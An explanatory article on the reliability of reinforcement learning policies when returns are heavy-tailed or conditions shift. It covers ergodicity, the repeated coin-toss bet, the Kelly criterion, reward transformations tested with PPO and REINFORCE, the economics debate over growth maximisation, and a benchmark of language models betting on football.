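# Reliability of reinforcement learning policies under distribution shift and heavy-tailed returns

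## Returns, heavy tails and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward, nearly always on average. Maximising the average is sensible for most purposes, but it works badly when a few extraordinary attempts supply most of the average, because an ordinary attempt then falls far below it. It also works badly when the agent is used in conditions that differ from those of its training. The two problems often occur together, because an advantage that depends on rare events can vanish after a small change in conditions.

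### Policies, rollouts and returns

The standard model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and reward $r$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which is often a neural network.

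One complete run of a policy is a rollout. For a language model, a rollout is one generated answer. The return $G$ is the sum of the rewards in one rollout, and many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The expected return, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$, is the average return over infinitely many rollouts of the same policy, and standard training searches for the policy that maximizes it. We use the median return to represent what an ordinary rollout yields, and call it the typical return.

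*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani et al., 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route is 10 steps long, but it leads through a crowd, and on average someone there wrecks the robot on one trip in 100. The safe route takes 20 steps. If a rollout is one trip, the direct policy returns 90 points with 99% probability and nothing otherwise, so its expected return is about 89, which is higher than the 80 points the safe policy always returns.

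That result depends on when the rollout ends. Suppose instead that a rollout lasts 1,000 trips, or until someone destroys the robot. The safe policy then returns 80,000 points. The direct policy has an expected return of about 8,910 points, because its robot completes 99 deliveries on average. Its median return is lower, at 6,120 points for 68 deliveries, because a minority of long-lived robots pull the average up. The direct route's rewards are also not ergodic: their average over many rollouts differs from their average over one very long rollout.

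### Light and heavy tails

The robot's average exceeds its median by less than half. Much larger gaps arise when the distribution of returns has a heavy tail. The tail is the probability $P(X > x)$ that a quantity $X$ exceeds $x$, for large $x$, and what matters is how fast this probability falls as $x$ grows. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, take the exponential distribution as the dividing line. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential:

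$$\limsup_{x \to \infty} \frac{P(X > x)}{e^{-\mu x}} = \infty \quad \text{for all } \mu > 0.$$

A distribution that is not heavy-tailed is light-tailed. The normal distribution and any distribution with a fixed upper limit are light-tailed. The definition concerns unusually high values. For unusually low values, such as disastrous returns, the same test applies to $-X$.

The exponential distribution with mean 1 has the tail $e^{-x}$. A lognormal variable is $e^{m + \sigma Z}$, where $Z$ follows the standard normal distribution. A Pareto variable has the tail $(x_m/x)^\alpha$, where $x_m$ is its smallest possible value, so its tail falls only as a power of $x$. The table compares one distribution of each kind, all with mean 1.

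| Distribution | Median | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 | Finite moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.69 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ | all |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.61 | 1 in 395 | 1 in 6 million | all |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.71 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40,000 | orders below 2 |

The lognormal and the Pareto give almost the same probability of a return above ten times the mean, but a return above a hundred times the mean is about 150 times more likely under the Pareto.

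The moment of order $p$, used in the last column, is the average of $|X|^p$. The first moment gives the mean, and a finite variance requires a finite second moment. Every moment of the exponential is finite, and so is the average of $e^{sX}$ for small positive $s$. The lognormal's moments are also finite, but they grow so fast with their order that the average of $e^{sX}$ is infinite for every positive $s$. Nair and colleagues prove that this property is equivalent to having a heavy tail. The Pareto has finite moments only for orders below $\alpha$. When $\alpha = 2$, its mean is finite but its variance is infinite, and when $\alpha \le 1$, even the mean is infinite.

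An average can be very misleading even when every moment is finite. The mean of a lognormal distribution is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times its median, which is a factor of 90 at $\sigma = 3$. If a policy's returns followed this distribution with $\sigma = 3$, only about 7% of rollouts would exceed the expected return.

Theorists of reinforcement learning usually use a different condition, based on moments. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) assumes only that the reward has a finite moment of order $1+\epsilon$, for some $0 < \epsilon \le 1$, whereas most earlier analyses assumed bounded or light-tailed rewards. Under this condition the mean exists, so maximizing the expected return still makes sense, but the variance may be infinite when $\epsilon < 1$. A Pareto reward with $\alpha = 1.5$ meets the condition for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. *Best-of-Both-Worlds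 for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption for losses and writes the order $1+\epsilon$ as $\alpha$, between 1 and 2. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) makes it for bandits, which are repeated choices without a changing state.

The weaker assumption slows learning. Theorists measure learning speed by regret, which is how much less total reward an agent collects while learning than the best policy would have. In Zhuang and Sui's bound, the regret from not knowing the transitions grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, and the regret from not knowing the rewards grows as $T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a million steps, these terms are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The rewards are therefore harder to learn than the transitions, whereas the reverse is true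 when rewards are bounded.

Papers define "heavy-tailed" differently. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if it has only a finite moment of order $1+\epsilon$. Read literally, this excludes the lognormal, which is heavy-tailed by the exponential test. *Quantile of Means* (2026) applies the term to losses whose variance is finite but unknown. The exponential test is more useful for judging whether an average describes an ordinary rollout, because it includes the lognormal.

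It is hard to establish empirically whether a given task has heavy tails. Zhuang and Sui list financial prices, network routing times and localization errors among the likely cases, and Huang and colleagues add online advertising. But Nair and colleagues describe how researchers in several sciences have announced heavy tails everywhere, and more careful statistics have later overturned part of the finding, as happened with the graph of the internet. A few enormous returns in a log are a reason to check the tail, but they are not enough to show that it is heavy.

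### Changed conditions and missing data

Distribution shift, in its broad sense, is any difference between the conditions or data a policy learned from and those it meets in use. It helps to separate changes in the world from gaps in the data. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, do this by writing out everything that happens in one step. The agent may not see the state $s$ itself but only an observation $o$ of it, such as a camera image, so the probability of a whole step is

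$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\, p(o \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, o)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(r \mid s, a, s').$$

Apart from the middle factor, the choice of action, each factor can change on its own. The paper builds all of these changes into one simple world, a grid of 30 by 30 cells in which an agent looks for a target among ten obstacles. It also tests learning agents under each kind of change.

- **Starting states.** The agent used to start on the bottom side of the grid and now starts on the right side. Target and obstacles stay where they were.
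- **Transitions.** The obstacles stood still and now move by one cell at every step, so the same action in the same place can lead somewhere else.
- **Rewards.** Reaching the target paid 10 points and now pays 1. The penalty for hitting an obstacle falls from 10 points to 1, and the cost of a move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1.
- **Observations.** The agent sees the cells around it, and the picture is now off by one cell in both directions. The grid itself has not changed.

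The action factor can also shift, for instance when engineers run the same network at lower numerical precision. Any of these changes can happen between training and use, or while the agent is still learning.

A distribution shift is a change in the mechanism that produces what the agent encounters. Obstacles that move by a fixed rule create a different scene at every step, but a shift occurs only when the rule itself changes. Some shifts do not show up in the agent's observations. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera mirrors the image. Despite both changes, the camera still shows "left" 70% of the time.

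Researchers who train policies from recorded data often use "distribution shift" to include the gap between the data and the policy trained on them. Wibowo and colleagues do not, because only the policy has changed. Suppose the delivery company trains a new policy only on a log of past trips, all by the safe route. The policy may come to overrate the direct route, which the log doesn't cover, even though the streets, the crowd, the points and the sensors are the same as before. The distinction matters in practice because a few hundred recorded trips through the crowd would close much of this gap, but old trips of that kind would be misleading if the crowd had since become more violent.

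### Three senses of reliability

"Reliable" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a policy or a training method can do well on one while failing another.

The oldest complaint about reliability is that training the same algorithm twice with different random seeds may produce one good policy and one useless one. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) separated this variation across training runs from variation across rollouts of a single finished policy. For both, they measured the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of results, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction of results. On control tasks and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for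 Cyber Defence* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the interquartile range for training runs and CVaR for the rollouts of each trained policy.

Whether variation across training runs or across rollouts of a trained policy matters more depends on the user. A laboratory that can train twenty policies and keep the best can tolerate erratic training, but someone who has bought one robot is affected by how much its policy's performance varies between rollouts.

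The remaining sense of reliability concerns changed conditions. For agents built on language models, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish consistency, which is behaving the same way under unchanged conditions, from robustness, which is maintaining performance when conditions change. To measure the consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, take the success rate $\hat{p}$ on that task, and average $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over all tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 1, while an agent that solves every task half the time scores 0, although both have a mean success rate of 50%. To measure robustness, they divide the success rate under altered conditions, such as rephrased instructions or failing tools, by the rate under the original conditions, and cap the ratio at 1.

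### Two policies with almost the same average

Suppose we have two policies for the same task. Policy A's return is uniformly distributed between 9 and 11, so its expected return is 10. Policy B's return is 1 in 99% of rollouts and 911 in the other 1%, so its expected return is 10.1. B is therefore the better policy by the usual objective, expected return, even though its typical return is 1.

Neither policy's returns are heavy-tailed by the strict definition, since both have an upper limit, but B's still cause the practical problems of a heavy tail. Some common statistics don't show this. For example, the interquartile range is 1 for A and 0 for B, which makes B look steadier. But CVaR over the worst tenth of rollouts is about 9.1 for A and 1 for B.

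Why does ordinary training prefer B, and what could it maximize instead to arrive at A? B's expected return of 10.1 is also hard to estimate. In a test of 100 rollouts, there is a 37% chance that the big return never occurs, which gives B an average return of 1, and a 26% chance that it occurs at least twice, which gives an average of 19 or more. How should a learner estimate such an average, and what if it has only a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more? The 911 may also be an error in measuring the reward. If a change in the world halves the chance of the big return, B's expected return drops to about 5.6, while A's may not change at all. Does training against bad luck also protect against changed conditions?

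B is still the right choice for some users. Someone who can run a policy 100 times and keep only the best result can expect about 578 from B, but will never get more than 11 from A.

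## Why maximizing the average favours rare large outcomes

An expected return is the sum of all possible returns, each weighted by its probability. Policy B's rare return of 911 contributes 9.11 to its expected return of 10.1, and the other 99% of rollouts contribute the remaining 0.99. The sum does not depend on how few rollouts produce the 9.11. In a task where gains compound, the imbalance grows with every step, and a policy can have an enormous expected return while losing almost everything in almost every rollout.

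### The coin-toss game

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) illustrates this with a repeated bet on a fair coin. Heads increases the gambler's wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. A gambler who starts with 100 has either 150 or 60 after one round, an average of 105. After two rounds, the four equally likely sequences of heads and tails lead to 225, 90, 90 and 36. The average has risen to 110.25, although three of the four outcomes are below 100.

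The mean grows by 5% a round, but the median shrinks, because a typical gambler gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, or a loss of about 5%. After 1,000 rounds, the mean is about 1.5 × 10²¹ and the median about 1.3 × 10⁻²³.

The gap is already wide in much shorter games. *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics* (Collins, 2024) reports a simulation of 10,000 players who each started with $100 and played 100 rounds. The median player finished with $0.52, and 86% of players lost money. The mean was $22,303, higher than the exact mean of about $13,150 because the sample happened to include some exceptionally lucky players.

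How lucky does a player have to be to matter to the mean? A game of $T$ rounds with $h$ heads multiplies the starting wealth by $1.5^h\, 0.6^{T-h}$. Weighting each result by its probability and regrouping the terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = 100\sum_{h=0}^{T}\binom{T}{h}\frac{1.5^h\,0.6^{T-h}}{2^T} = 100\cdot 1.05^T\sum_{h=0}^{T}\binom{T}{h}\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^h\left(\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^{T-h}.$$

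Each term of the last sum is the share of the mean that comes from games with $h$ heads. It is also the probability of getting $h$ heads from a coin that lands heads with probability 5/7. In a game of 1,000 rounds, most of the mean therefore comes from games with about 714 heads (standard deviation 14), while a fair coin gives about 500 (standard deviation 16).

Games with at least 714 heads supply about half of the mean and occur with probability of about 4 in 10⁴³. Games with at least 691 heads supply about 95% of it and occur with probability of about 1.5 in 10³⁴. A computer that had played a billion games every second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶ games, and would almost certainly not have produced one with at least 691 heads. A game needs at least 558 heads to end with more than the original 100, which happens in about 1 game in 7,000.

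The logarithm of the gambler's wealth is a sum of independent terms, one per round, so after many rounds the wealth is approximately lognormal, with $\sigma \approx 0.46\sqrt{T}$. By round 43, $\sigma$ reaches 3 and the mean is about 80 times the median. The returns of a game of fixed length are bounded, like policy B's, so they are not strictly heavy-tailed.

### What a standard algorithm learned

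Suppose the agent can choose the fraction $F$ of its wealth to stake in each round. If $F$ is constant, the expected return is $100(1+0.05F)^T$, which is highest at $F = 1$. Staking everything therefore solves the standard problem, whatever the length of the game. But any constant $F$ above one half makes the median shrink.

A learning algorithm trains on a finite number of rollouts, so it could conceivably miss this solution and do better as a result. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. They trained it with default settings for 100,000 episodes, then ran the finished policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The agent started each run with a wealth of 100, which it could have kept by refusing every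 bet, but its median return was 0.00025 and its mean return was 115.

PPO is supposed to maximize the mean, but the first agent's mean over 100 test runs was 115, while a second PPO agent, trained on the logarithm of its wealth, had a mean of 15,883. Baumann and colleagues explain that a few of the 100,000 training episodes produced very high returns, which led PPO to assign a high value to risky policies, but that 100 test runs were too few to include another such episode. When they ran the first policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010, above the second agent's mean over 100 runs.

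Even a million runs may have missed most of the true mean, because the outcomes that contribute most to it are so rare. The learned policy was less extreme than staking everything, since its median was far above 10⁻²¹. A constant stake of about 69% would give the measured median and an expected return of about 4 × 10¹⁶. This is only a rough guide because the learned policy may vary its stake with its wealth, but the true mean could easily be many orders of magnitude above the measured 48,010. The exact figures also vary between training runs, although the paper reports the same pattern each time.

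### Ergodic rewards

The coin toss separates two averages that often coincide. One is the average reward at a given step over infinitely many rollouts. The other is the average reward over all the steps of a single endless rollout. Rewards are ergodic if the two are equal at every step $t$, with probability 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} r_\tau.$$

For a gambler who stakes everything, the left side is $5 \cdot 1.05^{t-1}$, which grows without limit, and the right side is 0. If heads instead always pays $50 and tails always costs $40, both sides are $5. When Collins simulated this version, again with 10,000 players and 100 rounds, the mean wealth was $602 and the median was $600. But more than half of the players were in debt at some point, so ergodic rewards do not guarantee a safe path.

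In reinforcement learning, "ergodic" also has an older use, which describes the states rather than the rewards. Fixing a policy turns a Markov decision process into a Markov chain, a random sequence of states. Such a chain is ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle. After enough steps, the probability of being in each state no longer depends on where an ergodic chain started.

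The 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues proves that an ergodic chain has ergodic rewards if it has finitely many states, each reward depends only on the current transition, and the first state follows the chain's long-run distribution. If the first state follows a different distribution, the average over time and the average across runs agree only once the effect of the start has faded. The tutorial calls this asymptotic ergodicity, and it also holds for chains that pass through temporary states before settling into a single connected group of states.

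Rewards can be ergodic even when the chain is not. An agent that stays in its initial state forever and receives 1 point per step has ergodic rewards, although its state always depends on where it started. The 2023 paper's example of an ergodic chain with non-ergodic rewards is mistaken. In it, an agent moves at random between two states, worth +1 and −1. The spread of its total return grows without limit, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the total divided by $T$ tends to 0, as the definition requires.

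Ergodicity can fail in several ways. In the coin toss, the reward depends on the wealth built up from earlier rewards, which violates the Markov assumption. Including wealth in the state can restore the Markov property, but the rewards are still not ergodic because wealth never settles into a stable distribution. Multiplicative growth like this is common in finance and biology.

An absorbing state, one that the agent can never leave, also breaks ergodicity. In Russian roulette, for example, one in six people dies if many play one round each, but one person who keeps playing is certain to die eventually. Drifting conditions have a similar effect because the long-run distribution keeps changing. According to the tutorial, this can happen even when the rules are fixed, for instance when several agents learn at once and each one's opponents keep changing their behaviour.

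The remaining case is a world with disconnected regions. The tutorial gives the example of a company that may send its delivery robot to either a small town or a big city, where the risks differ. Suppose one route earns 100 points in the town and nothing in the city, a second does the reverse, and a third earns 60 in both. If the robot is equally likely to be sent to either place, the third route has the highest expected return, although it is not the best route in either. It is still a sensible choice if the robot must commit to a route before it knows where it is, but a robot that can find out first should adapt its route to the place.

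### The delivery robot, trip by trip

Non-ergodic rewards do not always make the expected return a bad objective. The delivery robot shows this, even though the tutorial uses it to introduce the problem. The direct route has the higher expected return over one trip, and the safe route has it over 1,000 trips. To find where the lead changes, we can compute the expected totals for any number of trips. The robot completes its $k$-th direct trip with probability $0.99^k$, so its expected total over $n$ trips is

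$$90\sum_{k=1}^{n}0.99^k = 8{,}910\,(1-0.99^n),$$

while the safe route earns $80n$.

| Trips | Safe route, total | Direct route, expected total | Direct route, median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 89 | 90 |
| 10 | 800 | 852 | 900 |
| 23 | 1,840 | 1,839 | 2,070 |
| 77 | 6,160 | 4,801 | 6,120 |
| 1,000 | 80,000 | 8,910 | 6,120 |

The safe route has the higher expected total from 23 trips onwards. An agent that maximizes its expected return over a working life of hundreds of trips would therefore avoid the crowd, even if it gave risk no special weight. The direct route has the higher median total until the 77th trip, so a robot that makes 50 trips would take the safe route if it maximized the expected total, but the direct route if it maximized the median.

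This ordering depends on counting trips rather than time. A direct trip takes 10 steps and a safe one 20, so the robot can attempt twice as many direct trips in the same time. The safe route overtakes the direct one in expected total only after about 1,900 steps, and in median total after about 1,530. Whether the horizon is measured in trips or steps, the safe route has the higher expected return once the horizon is long enough. The single-trip calculation is wrong because it leaves out the value of future deliveries.

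Discounting can bring this mistake back. If each trip counts less than about 0.92 times as much as the one before, the direct route has the higher expected discounted return even over an unlimited number of trips. Engineers often choose a discount factor that makes training stable, but in a task with irreversible failures it also determines how much risk the agent takes.

The coin toss is a more serious problem for the expected return because no horizon fixes it. Staking everything maximizes the expected return over 1, 100 or 1,000 rounds, and a longer game only makes the typical result worse. The reward for each of the robot's trips has a fixed limit, so survival cannot become ever more profitable. In the coin toss, games with about five heads in every seven rounds become rarer as the game gets longer, but their payoff grows by about 15% a round while their probability falls by only about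 9%.

### Why average-reward methods do not help

Average-reward reinforcement learning might seem to be the natural solution, since it aims to maximize long-run performance per step. Its objective is

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right].$$

This works for the robot. The direct route's expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, so its average per trip falls towards 0, while the safe route's stays at 80.

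Maximizing the long-run average reward fails for the coin toss because it takes the expectation before the limit, as both papers by Baumann's group point out. For a constant stake $F$, the expected wealth divided by the number of rounds is $100(1+0.05F)^T/T$. This grows without limit for every stake above 0, and it grows fastest at $F = 1$. The expectation already includes the extremely lucky games before $T$ goes to infinity.

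If we follow one rollout to infinity first, wealth divided by $T$ instead tends to 0 for any constant stake above one half and grows without limit for any constant stake between 0 and one half. Whether staking everything looks ideal or ruinous therefore depends on the order of the two operations. But following one rollout first still gives stakes of 10% and 40% the same infinite value. To compare them, we need the growth rate of a single rollout, which for this game is the long-run average change in the logarithm of wealth.

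### Is growth a matter of taste?

Much of this analysis comes from a dispute in economics. In expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, each level of wealth $x$ has a utility $u(x)$, and the best option is the one with the highest average utility. If $u(x) = x$, this is the same as maximizing average wealth. If $u$ curves so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, a person who maximizes average utility is cautious. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters argued that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity indiscriminately. Peters and others have developed an alternative, ergodicity economics, in which people maximize the growth rate of their own wealth over time.

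Economists had been arguing about that rule for decades. In the 1971 paper *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, Paul Samuelson rejected the idea that maximizing growth at each stage comes close to maximizing expected utility over a long sequence. The two are exactly equivalent only for a person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), Samuelson kept his own tastes but conceded that someone who maximizes average log wealth will end up richer than a person who shares them, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of plays grows.

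The two positions are consistent, because a strategy that almost always finishes ahead can still finish far behind in the remaining cases. Someone who values every dollar equally would knowingly accept a loss in almost every coin-toss game for the sake of the 10²³.

In a standard investment problem, how much an investor should put into a risky asset depends on their taste for risk. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares two investors. A growth maximizer invests a share of their wealth equal to the asset's expected return above the safe interest rate, divided by the variance of its returns. An expected-utility investor divides that share by a coefficient of risk aversion. With an excess return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, the growth maximizer borrows to invest 150% of their wealth, while an expected-utility investor with a coefficient of 3 invests 50%.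 They invest the same share only when the coefficient is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. Toda admits that this objection to growth maximization won't persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility theory, and mainly criticizes ergodicity economics for producing few testable predictions.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, deny that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory applies to a decision that one person makes once, so it requires neither averaging over time nor copies of the person in parallel universes. They also give a case in which maximizing the growth rate leads to an absurd choice. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds. Under option A, each round divides the person's wealth by 1,000, which leaves less than a cent at the end. Under option B, each round multiplies it by 10 with a probability of 99.99%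 and otherwise by 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Option A has the higher growth rate because B's rare disaster is so extreme, but B leaves the person with $10 million more than 99.9% of the time.

Rollouts in reinforcement learning are finite. Over three rounds in this example, the growth rate describes the typical result even worse than the mean does, because it depends on a disaster that will probably not occur for thousands of rounds. A growth-maximizing policy can also do very badly in a particular rollout. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the growth rule but reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. The median of 1,000 such rollouts turned $1,000 into $17,269, and the worst ended with $18.

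In the September 2026 version of their paper, Peters and Adamou define a growth-optimal choice without mentioning utility, as the option that, given enough time, has a probability arbitrarily close to 1 of leaving the person with more wealth than any alternative would. They then prove that this agrees with maximizing expected utility when the utility function matches the way wealth changes. The matching function is linear when gains and losses are fixed amounts and logarithmic when they are proportional to wealth. On this view, a person's circumstances determine their utility function, not their taste. Peters and Adamou write that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility" because a gambler with linear utility who keeps accepting the coin toss will almost surely see that utility fall by about 5% per round.

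Other critics have objected that the growth rule avoids the real problem, because it compares options only in a limit where uncertainty has vanished. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, answer that uncertainty is large where their model operates. The coin toss supports them. After 1,000 rounds, the gambler has almost certainly lost money, but one standard deviation either way still changes the gambler's wealth by a factor of about two million.

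The definition that Peters and Adamou propose gives a good reason to care about growth, but it does not oblige anyone to. It requires an advantage in nearly every case and ignores how large the outcomes are in the remaining cases. In 1979 Samuelson accepted that maximizing growth has this advantage, but he still preferred something else. The essay *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility* explains the disagreement in the same way, noting that most arguments from repeated bets assume that we care about typical outcomes, while a strict expected-utility maximizer cares about average ones. Mathematics cannot settle which of the two a learning agent should pursue, so its designer has to decide.

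Collins describes a 2024 experiment in which Skjold and colleagues tested whether people behave as the growth rule predicts. They had the same participants bet under both additive and multiplicative rules, and estimated a risk parameter that is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. The estimates were about 0.1 under additive rules and 1 under multiplicative rules, close to the predictions. Collins considers this a strong result despite complications such as abstract images in place of numbers and payments that depended on other participants' scores. Doctor and colleagues had criticized an earlier experiment of this kind because its multiplicative bets were harder to assess, which could itself make people more cautious. Evidence about how people bet does not establish what a machine should maximize.

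It is more useful for a designer to ask who receives the returns. Peters has argued that an average over many rollouts is physically meaningful when many individuals pool and share their results. Collins applies this to genes, which exist as copies in many bodies at once, so a gene can benefit from the average even if most of its carriers do badly. The owner of many agents may be in a similar position, but it matters when the returns are shared. If gamblers play 1,000 rounds separately and pool their wealth only at the end, no feasible number of them would come near the mean. If three gamblers divide their wealth equally after every round, their typical wealth grows by about 1.6% per round, and with ten it grows by about 4%.

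## Optimizing the growth of a single run

Designers can build the growth rate of a single long rollout into training in several ways. Researchers have transformed the reward, added an estimate of growth to the objective, and trained agents on the same decision many times in a row. Most of their tests use the coin-toss game or tasks not much larger.

### The best stake in the coin toss

Suppose an agent stakes a constant fraction $F$ of its wealth in each round. Heads then adds $\ln(1+0.5F)$ to the logarithm of its wealth, and tails adds $\ln(1-0.4F)$, whether the agent is rich or poor. These changes are ergodic, so their expected value is also the growth rate of a single endless rollout:

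$$g(F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+0.5F) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-0.4F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+0.1F-0.2F^2).$$

The expression in the last bracket has the derivative $0.1-0.4F$, which is zero at $F = 0.25$. An agent that stakes a quarter of its wealth multiplies it by $\sqrt{1.0125}$ in a typical round, a gain of about 0.6%. Choosing the stake that maximizes this growth is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. For a bet that gains a fraction $b$ of the stake with probability $p$ and otherwise loses a fraction $a$ of it, the best fraction of wealth to stake is $p/a - (1-p)/b$.

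The PPO agent that Baumann and colleagues trained on log wealth pursued this objective. They also trained an agent with a transformation they estimated from data. The table compares these two agents, and the one trained on plain wealth, with the calculated results of a constant 25% stake. As before, the agents' figures come from 100 test rollouts of 1,000 rounds.

| Training reward | Median return | Mean return |
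|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |
| None (constant 25% stake) | 49,800 | 25 million |

With either transformed reward, the agent learned a winning policy instead of a losing one, but neither agent reached the best median. A constant stake of about 10% would give almost exactly the same median and mean as the agent trained on log wealth, so PPO probably stopped at a policy that was too cautious. In some other training runs, agents with transformed rewards got stuck at a stake of zero. The logarithm is exactly the right objective for this game, so the learned transformation's higher median must come from differences in training or from chance.

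Returns remain heavy-tailed when the policy maximizes growth. At a 25% stake, the expected return after 1,000 rounds is still about 500 times the median, but the median now grows too.

### Learning the transformation from data

In most tasks nobody knows in advance that the logarithm, or any other function, is the right one. The method of Baumann and colleagues looks for a function $h$ of the return $R$ whose changes have the same spread everywhere. If $v(u)$ is the variance of the next change when the return is currently $u$, that function is

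$$h(x) = \int^{x} \frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}}.$$

In the coin toss, the spread of the next change is proportional to current wealth, so $\sqrt{v(u)}$ is a constant times $u$ and the integral is a logarithm. If gains and losses are fixed amounts, $v$ is constant and $h$ is a straight line, which leaves the objective unchanged.

To estimate $v$, the algorithm records the returns along a rollout and plots the logarithm of each squared change against the return just before it. It fits a smooth curve to the points, exponentiates it to get a positive estimate, and computes the integral. The algorithm uses squared changes instead of the variance because the average change can vary with the return. In the coin toss, the variance and the expected squared change are both proportional to $u^2$. One rollout at full stake was enough to learn the transformation for this game.

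Constant variance is a weaker condition than ergodicity, which also requires the average change to stay constant. The shape of the function also matters. When the researchers instead used a fixed exponential transformation from risk-averse reinforcement learning, PPO learned to refuse every bet.

For tasks in which the policy affects how returns develop, they built the method into REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-learning algorithms. REINFORCE completes a whole rollout before each update, so the agent can re-estimate the transformation each time. Needing whole rollouts is a restriction, since many modern algorithms update from fragments of them. Because $h$ depends only on the return so far, it transforms a given return the same way in a safe state and a dangerous one.

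They tested this version on two standard control tasks. In cart-pole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The pole's length was 0.5 in training and 1 in testing, and the episodes went from 100 steps to 200. The transformed version came slightly closer to the maximum of 200 points than ordinary REINFORCE did. In reacher, an agent steers a jointed arm towards a target, and one link of the arm was lengthened from 1 in training to 1.5 in testing. The transformed version still worked with the longer link, while ordinary REINFORCE ended close to the minimum reward.

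These tests are weak evidence that pursuing growth protects against changed conditions. They cover five runs per method and one altered length per task, and the only baseline is a basic algorithm that practitioners seldom use for such problems. The cart-pole result is also hard to attribute to ergodicity. The agent earns 1 point for every step the pole stays up, so the return grows by the same amount at each step until the pole falls. The estimated transformation should therefore be a straight line, which would only rescale the objective.

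### What happens when the estimate is wrong

The coin toss shows how sensitive a growth-optimal policy can be to a shift. If the probability of heads drops from 50% to 45%, the best stake falls from 25% to 2.5%. An agent that keeps staking 25% loses about 0.5% in a typical round.

Professional gamblers guard against such errors with fractional Kelly, staking a fixed fraction of what the formula recommends. In the original game, staking half the Kelly amount reduces the growth rate by only a quarter and halves the volatility. If the probability of heads is 45%, the same stake loses only about 0.1% per round.

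Kelly's theory also shows how growth depends on the accuracy of the gambler's beliefs. Take a gambler who spreads the whole bankroll over the possible outcomes in proportion to their estimated probabilities $p$, at odds that imply probabilities $q$ and include no bookmaker's margin. If the true probabilities are $p^*$, the growth rate is

$$g = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p).$$

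Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The bankroll grows only if the gambler's estimates are closer to the truth than the market's.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could meet this condition. The agents bet through a simulated 2023–24 season of English Premier League football, with historical data, real bookmakers' odds and tools to build forecasting models. The reward after each day of matches was the change in the logarithm of the bankroll. All five models tested in early 2026 lost money on average over five attempts, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Six of the 25 attempts lost the entire bankroll.

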